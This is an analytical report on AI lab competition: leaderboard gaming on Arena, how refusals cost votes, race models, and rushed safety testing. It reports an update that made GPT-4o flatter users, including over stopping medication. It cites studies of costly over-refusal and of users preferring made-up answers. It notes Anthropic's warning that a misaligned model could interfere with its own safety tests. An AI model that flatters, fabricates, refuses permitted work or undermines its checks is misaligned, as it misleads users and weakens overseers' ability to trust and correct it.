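The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with an average score of 1200. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in their text, but about 100 points from testing 10 in their summary. Those figures imply that the versions' scores had standard deviations of 27 and 65 points, far larger than luck alone would produce at 1,000 votes. In a public reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a little less than the 15 in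 the table.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site. Several of them worked for Cohere, a lab that competes on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena that the models were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that could hide the lower score would have gained four places from noise.

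Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the researchers reported the extreme ends of the two versions' scores.

Much of the dispute is about whether choosing the better of two different versions counts as gaming. Arena says private testing helps labs find their best models, which is what a good benchmark should do. Suppose a lab tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 11 points. The best measured score will be about 37 points above the average. About 24 of those points come from picking a version that Arena's users prefer, and 13 come from luck. New votes after the launch will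 gradually remove the 13 points but not the 24. Customers benefit from the 24 points only if they want the same things as Arena's voters.

In response, Arena said it would mark which models it had retired and state explicitly that every lab may test several versions. It would also label a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A lab that tested exactly 10, with 2,000 votes each, would avoid the label and still gain about 12 points from luck. If Arena kept the old votes, 2,000 new votes would reduce that gain to 6 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to about 1. The press reports a model's rank at launch, when the inflation is largest.

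Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and suggested limiting each lab to about three versions at a time. With 2,000 votes per version, that limit would cut the expected gain from luck to 7 points, compared with 16 for Meta's 27 versions. Arena promised neither measure in its reply.

Luck inflates the top scores even if every lab enters only one model, because the model in first place is more likely than most to have been lucky. According to calculations in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving this inflation takes about four times as many test questions. The paper recommends that labs claim the best performance only when their lead is larger than the expected inflation.

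Adding models to a leaderboard can also reorder the models already on it. Suppose B beats A in 52 of 100 votes, but A beats a weaker model, C, in 60 of 100 and B beats C in 57. The best-fitting scores put B about 2 points ahead of A. If ten copies of C join and get the same results, A moves about 16 points ahead of B, because the matches against C and its copies now outweigh the match between A and B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of whichever model helped it most could raise a model by up to 15 places, in one case from nineteenth to fourth, although 1 to 7 places was more typical. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines the incentive to enter many versions of one model and proposes a correction to the scores.

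### The Llama 4 that customers didn't get

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that it ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because Maverick didn't seem better than models that ranked below it.

Meta released a different model for download from the one ranked on Arena. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), TechCrunch noticed that Meta's own materials described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. It gave longer, more polished answers and used more emojis than the released version. When Arena later tested the released version, it came 32nd.

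Arena said at the time that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the model to please voters. A few weeks later, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The Maverick case shows that this policy failed at least once.

In this case, competition for rank changed Meta's advertising more than its product. Meta gave developers a version of Maverick that it hadn't tuned for Arena's voters, and many of them may have preferred it, since emojis aren't useful in tasks such as sorting invoices. But anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank was misled, because a different version had earned that rank.

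### Training a model to please voters

A lab that wants to train for Arena needs to know what Arena's users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all matches, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large labs happen to have several of them.

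Arena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it put at 40.9% of the total rather than 8.8%. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open." In the paper, fully open-source models make up 8.9% and models with only public weights make up 29.7%, for a combined 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, keeping the training budget the same. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of Arena's, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would react. The researchers note that models' results on ArenaHard correlate 98.6% with their results on Arena. But that figure comes from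 comparing models in general, and training on Arena data might raise a model's scores from the AI judge more than its scores from human voters.

Others have also noticed a gap between rank and usefulness. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found Claude 3.5 to be one of the strongest models for everyday use while it ranked much lower on Arena. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

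Style is the easiest thing to adapt. A voter who compares two answers in half a minute may not check the facts, but can see at once which answer is longer and has neater headings. In August 2024 Arena introduced its correction for style, which it later applied to the main ranking by default. The correction uses the votes to estimate how many points are due to differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and GPT-4o mini moved down, which fits Karpathy's impression.

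The correction covers only the features that Arena measures. A lab can still gain votes with a warmer tone or more compliments, and if Arena corrects for those too, other features will remain uncorrected. The correction can also be unfair to a model whose answers are long because they contain more useful information, since Arena counts useful text and padding alike.

OpenAI had a problem with flattery in April 2025 that wasn't caused by a leaderboard. An update to GPT-4o made the model praise almost anything users told it, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users liked the new version in trials before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something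 was off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up, like an Arena vote, is a judgment of one answer made before the user finds out whether the advice was any good. Closing Arena wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter people, because any lab that needs subscribers to renew has a reason to train on what they like and can measure it with its own users. The backlash also shows a limit to this strategy, since flattery that pleases one person looks ridiculous once thousands of people compare screenshots.

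### What a refusal costs

Safeguards can lower a model's rank too, because voters dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined almost 50,000 Arena matches in which the user sent a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort all the answers by whether the model refused and why.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
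|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. Answers that gave a warning and then helped did slightly better than ordinary ones, so voters don't seem to object to caution itself. Pasch also found that voters were more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

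If a tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer gets 51.5% of the vote and an ethical refusal gets 28.5%. A model that refuses an extra 2.7% of requests would therefore lose about 0.6 percentage points of its votes, or 4 points of its score, which is enough to drop it a place or two near the top of the ranking. Anthropic's first prototype filter, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic, would have lowered a model's score by about 70 points. Its newer filter flags 0.05% of requests and would lower the score by less than a tenth of a point. A lab that cares about rank therefore has a strong reason to make its filters precise, but would gain little rank by removing one that already is.

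These estimates assume that the refusals caused the losses. But models refuse some kinds of request more than others, and people who send those requests may vote differently. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tries to isolate the effect of refusal by using the randomness in how models choose their words, which sometimes leads the same model to refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev searched real chat logs for such cases and checked whether the user sent another message.

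Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and chat log. In seven of them, a refusal made the user less likely to continue the conversation, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, while GPT-4o's was about 3 points among users who sent risky requests. Kireyev measured whether people continue a conversation, not whether they keep their subscription, so how much a false refusal costs a lab remains uncertain.

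Voters who don't check answers may also favor a model that makes one up over a model that says it can't answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

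The incentive to loosen safeguards also differs between labs. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how people choose between models that might refuse. Commercial models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. If every developer had to apply the same rules, the commercial labs could gain market share. A large lab might therefore support strict rules for everyone but lose customers to rivals if it applied them alone. None of these studies examines whether a lab has loosened its safeguards to gain rank.

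### Whether competition makes models alike

Rank can also affect which skills a lab works on. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat this as a game in which each lab divides its spending among skills such as coding, maths and writing. Lab i's payoff is its average win rate against its rivals minus its costs:

payoff = average over rivals j of [ Σ wₖ × P(aᵢₖ − aⱼₖ) ] − cost

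The weight wₖ is skill k's share of the ranking, aᵢₖ is lab i's ability at skill k, and P turns the difference between two labs' abilities into a chance of winning. The researchers look for Nash equilibria, in which no lab could do better by changing only its own spending.

If the labs are equally good at improving every skill, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. If they have different strengths, they may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two skills, say coding and writing, each count for half. Spending x on its stronger skill gives a lab an ability of ln(1 + x), and spending x on its weaker skill gives a quarter of that. Each unit of spending costs 1/18. In equilibrium, one lab spends one unit on coding and the other spends one unit on writing, and each wins two-thirds of the votes in its own speciality and a third in the other's. Spending slightly more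 on its stronger skill would raise a lab's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which only just covers the cost, while spending on its weaker skill would raise it by 1/36 per unit.

Labs with very different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, where one skill makes up 65% of the ranking, two such labs end up with almost the same balance of skills.

Raman and colleagues compared the theory with Arena scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. They found groups of similar labs rather than one common pattern. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and maths. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a different group. Some differences lasted throughout the period, but labs became less specialised towards the end.

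Labs also tend to improve most where they are furthest behind. If a lab trails the leader by 30 points in maths and by 20 in coding, its next model typically gains about 5 points more in maths than in coding. Luck could explain some of this, since a lab whose model got an unlucky maths score will probably score higher with its next one. The researchers' checks suggest that luck doesn't explain all of it. They don't claim that leaderboards cause the pattern, and customer complaints about a model's maths would have the same effect.

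The top of the ranking has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. A 10-point improvement now moves a model past more rivals than it used to, which makes private testing and style changes more worthwhile.

Customers have continued to use models from several labs as the models have become closer in quality. Raman and colleagues used an "effective number" of developers to measure how widely OpenRouter use was spread among them. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers seem to find the models different enough to use several, although growth in new kinds of work could also explain the increase.

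Donahue and Raghavan (2026) prove in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* that ranking by win rate can encourage developers to make similar models, which leaves users worse off. For example, suppose an existing model scores 4 out of 10 on both coding and writing. A near-copy that scores 4.1 on both beats it every time, while a specialist that scores 10 on coding and 3 on writing wins only half the time. But a user who can choose between the existing model and the new one for each task gets an average score of 4.1 if the new model is the near-copy and 7 if it is the specialist.

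The proposed solution is a weighted win rate that gives more credit for better answers. If each win in this example counted in proportion to the quality of the winning answer, the specialist would average 5 points per task and the near-copy 4.1. But Arena's voters choose between two answers without rating either one, so the organisers would need another way to measure quality.

### When only the place matters

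Raman and colleagues assume labs care about their share of the votes. But a lab that wants the headline for first place gains as much from beating a rival by one point as by 50. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model labs that are rewarded for their rank and can spend resources on training for the test to raise their scores. They prove that on current benchmarks this contest generally has no stable outcome.

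Suppose model A would score 70 and model B 68 without training for the test. First place is worth $10 million, and each extra point costs $1 million. If neither lab trains for the test, B's lab can take first place for slightly over $2 million. A's lab can then retake it cheaply, and the two keep overtaking each other until B's lab would have to spend more than $10 million and gives up. A's lab then has no reason to keep spending, but if it stops, B's lab can start again.

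Chen and colleagues propose that the organisers train every model on the same task-specific data before the test. Each model then gets the easy gains, and any further gain takes much more training. In a case study with 3,000 steps of such training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, labs then stop training for the test and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. The organisers would need to be able to train the models, so labs that keep their weights secret would have to cooperate.

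### Ranking models by safety

If labs work on whatever improves their rank, including safety in the ranking might encourage them to make safer models. Raman and colleagues' game suggests that safety would need to count for a lot. Suppose all labs are equally capable, spending x on a quality gives an ability of ln(1 + x), and each unit costs 1/40. In equilibrium, each lab spends 10w − 1 units on a quality with a weight of w, or nothing if w is less than a tenth. Each lab spends 4 units on a quality that makes up half the ranking, 1 on one that makes up a fifth, and none on one that makes up a twentieth. Adding a few safety questions to a general index could therefore have no effect.

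A separate safety ranking avoids that problem. Arena introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026, which could make up for some of the rank that labs lose elsewhere because of safeguards. But a high place on a safety ranking helps a lab only if people use that ranking to choose models. Companies have more reason to do so than Arena's voters, since a company may have to pay for the damage if its AI agent deletes a customer's records.

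Votes would be a poor basis for a safety ranking because voters punish even correct refusals. Tests are better, but a test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. The organisers would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, and decide how many are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer. Different users, such as a bank and a chemistry teacher, would probably choose different numbers.

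Labs could also game a safety ranking by testing many versions or by entering a more cautious model than the one they sell. Training every model before the test, as Chen and colleagues propose for other benchmarks, would make this worse because it could teach a carelessly trained model to behave well during the test while customers still got the careless version. A safety ranking should instead test the models customers use, through ordinary accounts and without telling the labs when the tests take place.

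## How rivals' launches move release dates and shorten testing

A lab with a finished model has to decide how much longer to test it. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cost the lab $500 million, and two more weeks of testing would halve that chance. The extra testing would reduce the lab's expected loss by $25 million. If the delay costs $10 million in sales, the lab should wait. But if there is also a 40% chance that a rival will launch in those two weeks and take $50 million of business, the expected cost of waiting rises to $30 million, and the lab does better to release the model now.

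The $50 million a lab would lose by waiting would go to its rival, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. A serious fault could also hurt people who have never dealt with the lab. Labs can therefore release models too early for the public's good even if each has correctly judged the risk to itself.

Investors facing uncertainty normally benefit from waiting, because they can learn more before committing. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models how the fear that a rival will move first can outweigh that benefit, even when the technology could cause a global catastrophe.

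### Taking fewer precautions to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

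Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

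When the importance of skill (µ) and the enmity between teams (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. Raising µ also lowers the risk, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety.

The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. When µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution. If each team learns only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if both capabilities are public, it is 42%. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but if it knows a rival is close behind, being careful could lose it the race.

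Leaderboards publish this kind of information, and the leaders on Arena's text ranking are only a few points apart, which would be dangerous under the model. But later work weakens the conclusion about information. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public knowledge can lower the risk when rivals discover they are far apart and raise it when they discover they are close. *Information in risky technology races* warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

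### Whether two labs can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, on a scale where a lab's top speed is 1. There is no danger while the most capable model stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once either lab passes this threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

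At top speed, a lab's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the risk is the same at every point past the threshold, the result depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 40% a year and β is 30%. If both labs race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow by 5%. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and the labs race if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%. A lab that slowed down while its rival kept racing would lose 20 percentage points of yearly growth, so it would slow down alone only if the risk were above 20%.

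Between 5% and 20%, the labs could settle into either pattern. Both would be better off going slowly, but each will do so only if it expects the other to respond. That could explain why the heads of several labs said in September 2026 that they supported slowing AI development while their companies kept releasing models. The agreement in the model is also hard on whichever lab is ahead, because it has to wait while its rival catches up.

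Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 2.5% and 10%. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a lab can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. With the original numbers, a discount rate of 15% a year and a 6% risk, the labs can keep to the safe pace only if a hidden model becomes public within about eight months. At a 10% risk, they can keep to it even if the model stays hidden for more than three years.

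Information reduces danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model because labs can use what they learn to respond to a rival that breaks an agreement. It can increase danger in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, where teams can use it only to decide how much safety to give up.

Neither model describes an ordinary chatbot launch well. An assistant that gives bad medical advice can hurt its users and its maker, but it is unlikely to end a competitor's profits. When the shared risk is that low, the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model race and their shareholders benefit, but the model leaves out harm to users.

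### How the number of labs changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

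With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of destroying $100 billion of value at every firm and a 40% chance of earning the winner $100 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion. A firm that stays out while three others race expects to lose $60 billion. If joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and doesn't change the risk, its expected loss falls to $50 billion, so it joins. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

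More computing power brings AGI closer, but when only a few firms are racing, they also spend enough of it on safety to lower the risk. A firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly may lead its rivals to slow down.

Adding competitors does not increase danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through a risky activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger comes from having at least two players, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the results differ because of their assumptions. The number of labs alone is not enough to justify merging them to make AI safer.

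### How much of the race is commercial

Gan uses a contest model to separate the commercial reasons for speed from other reasons. Gan applies the 18-month scenario described earlier to three competing labs and asks how much an extra month of delay must lower the total hazard for the labs to accept the delay.

If one rule binds all three labs, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is simply the rate at which they discount later profits. A lab that chooses its own speed asks for much more:

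0.25% + 0.50% + 7.5% = 8.25%

The 0.50% arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that would result if all labs changed speed together, and the 7.5% because a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market.

| Situation | Months to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
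| Three labs, with a head start worth half as much | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, with no commercial value in a head start | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If a head start had no commercial value, the risk would fall by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. This overstates the role of commerce, because the commercial contest and labs' failure to count all the danger their research adds reinforce each other. If each lab first counted all that danger, the risk would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the 69 points. The two calculations average 65%, or 44% when Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe.

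One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Even if every lab is required to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, the risk is still 54%, partly because labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

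These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, especially the value of a head start, on which the evidence is mixed. In the model, a lab that arrives a year before two equal rivals wins the market 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time without the head start. The advantage would be smaller if consumers switch chatbots often and larger if businesses stay with their provider.

### A race between people

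In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

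The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, and earned more if they chose Unsafe. But the winner risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, even players in the riskiest group can raise their expected score by choosing Unsafe once. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the expected score is about 99 points.

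The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

A rival's last move mattered more. In the fullest versions of the analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and the race was at its average position, seeing the other player choose Unsafe raised the player's odds of choosing it next by 80% to 90%.

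The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 27% to 34%. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions, and the researchers hadn't planned to test it. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

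Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. The setback also affected only the person who took the risk, while a faulty AI model can hurt customers and strangers. A lab has safety staff, lawyers and a reputation, and it can lose far more than £2. The experiment makes it plausible that people copy a rival's risky behaviour, but showing that companies do so requires evidence from actual launches.

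### Nine days to test GPT-4o

On May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could talk with users and respond to images. Kahn, Goldman and Hays report in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (2024) that OpenAI chose the date to take attention from Google. Their sources said safety staff had nine days to assess the model and worked more than 20 hours a day. The staff asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date couldn't move.

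OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked evaluators in advance. It had also agreed with Murati that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

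The fallback makes the case less alarming, because OpenAI had fixed the date without committing to the newest version. The safety work also began before the final week. OpenAI says more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it used weaknesses in earlier versions to design later tests. The company denied cutting corners and said it had held back some audio and video features for more safety work.

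Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI hadn't entirely finished or verified its tests of GPT-4o by launch day. A researcher later found signs that the model was more persuasive than the company's own limit for release allowed. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests and stood by its original rating of medium risk. Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from the published accounts.

Even so, this is the best-documented case of a rival's schedule shortening safety work. Several people agree that the launch date was fixed and that staff wanted more time. Another two weeks would have given staff 23 days instead of nine, and OpenAI would mainly have lost the chance to take a day of headlines from Google.

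Competition for investors can have the same effect without a rival's launch. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 that September, while it was trying to raise up to $7 billion. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that Altman wanted to release it quickly to show investors that OpenAI still led. Many staff thought o1 wasn't ready, and the team that refines a model's behaviour, normally before launch, was still working on o1 weeks after its release. Two members of OpenAI's board committee on safety replied that o1 had gone through rigorous tests. OpenAI also let customers know that o1 was unfinished by calling it a preview, but the label didn't make the model safer.

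### What moved after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It performed well for its price and attracted worldwide attention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised, "We will pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Chief executives rarely say so directly that a competitor has changed their release plans.

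It is less clear which releases moved. According to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, Altman added that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research plans. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31, but that was roughly on schedule, since Altman had said two weeks earlier that it was a couple of weeks away. BGR guessed that the full o3 model might come sooner, but OpenAI didn't release it until April. OpenAI may have moved the release of deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which came out on February 2, but it never confirmed this.

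Altman's post is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to react but weak evidence that it shortened any tests, because a company can also bring a launch forward by skipping a waiting list, moving engineers from another project or cutting a marketing campaign.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, and one who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

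Faster tests can explain part of the change. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a lab that has tested several similar models knows which problems to look for. Automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for, and those are the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time".

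A lab today would lose a lot by testing a model for six months, because the model could be out of date before the tests ended. The pressure to shorten testing exists even when no rival is about to launch, so a search for launches that followed a competitor's announcement would miss it.

Leaks are also likely to overrepresent rushed launches, because employees who think a launch was rushed have more reason to call a reporter than those who had plenty of time. Most of the leaks come from OpenAI, which could mean that it rushes more than other labs or that its staff talk to the press more.

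### The "code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it took first place on Arena. About two weeks later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo that told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal daily briefing called Pulse. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, on December 11.

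The memo, which reached the press, is good evidence that Google's launch changed OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI delayed advertising, which could have helped pay for free users, to improve ChatGPT. The delay makes sense if losing users to Gemini would have cost OpenAI more than the postponed ad revenue.

The link to GPT-5.2's release date is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the company had worked on it for many months and the code red wasn't the reason it came out that week. Both accounts can be true, because a company can't train a new flagship model from scratch in 23 days, but it can decide to stop improving one that is nearly ready. There is no good evidence that OpenAI shortened the safety tests. The reported objections were about quality, and the company published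 a safety report on launch day.

### Launches on the same day in 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic moved its announcement up by 15 minutes. The companies were competing for attention, but such a small change can't have affected testing.

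In its safety report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software for its own tests. Anthropic warned that a model with bad aims could interfere with the tests meant to catch it. The disclosure doesn't give the source of the pressure, which could have been a rival's plans or a launch date Anthropic had chosen months before.

It is also difficult to tell how much rivals influenced later launches. Google's Gemini 4 Argon replaced Opus 5.5 at the top of Arena's text ranking after four days. Google could have changed its announcement date in that time, but Argon must already have been nearly ready. Anthropic's brief withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is also hard to interpret. Another month of tests might have found the way around its safeguards, or the weakness might have been discovered only after millions of people had used the model.

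### Safety reports that arrive after the model

Labs usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. Several have released a model first and the document later.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | Published its risk ratings at launch, with details to follow |
| OpenAI's deep research | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | Began with subscribers to the $200 plan |
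| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | Called the first release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Said it wasn't a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 | None at launch |

A safety report can come out late even if the testing was done on time, because writing up results takes time. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its experimental release. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 is also defensible, because the company already sold more capable models, although many developers used GPT-4.1 in their products.

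The delay in publishing test results still matters because a lab gets most of its publicity in the first few days after a release. By the time outside researchers can read about the tests, customers have adopted the model and the press has moved on to another one. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" let a lab compete for users and rank before it has met its own standards for a full release. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released under one of these labels, went straight to first place on Arena, where voters judged its answers as they did those of any finished model.

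Late reports also make it harder to find out whether rivals' launches shorten tests. If every report gave the dates when the lab finished the model and when each test began and ended, researchers could compare testing times for launches that closely followed a competitor's with those for other launches. Labs already have these dates, and publishing them after release would reveal little that a competitor could use.

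## When safety rules delay or stop a release

Labs sometimes hold back a model even if that lets a rival release first. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a flagship model shortly before its planned launch, and two months later Anthropic paused some releases and postponed training its next model. Both gave safety as the reason. The labs' published rules provide for such decisions, but they also allow a lab to take fewer precautions when its competitors are careless.

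### How a framework holds up a launch

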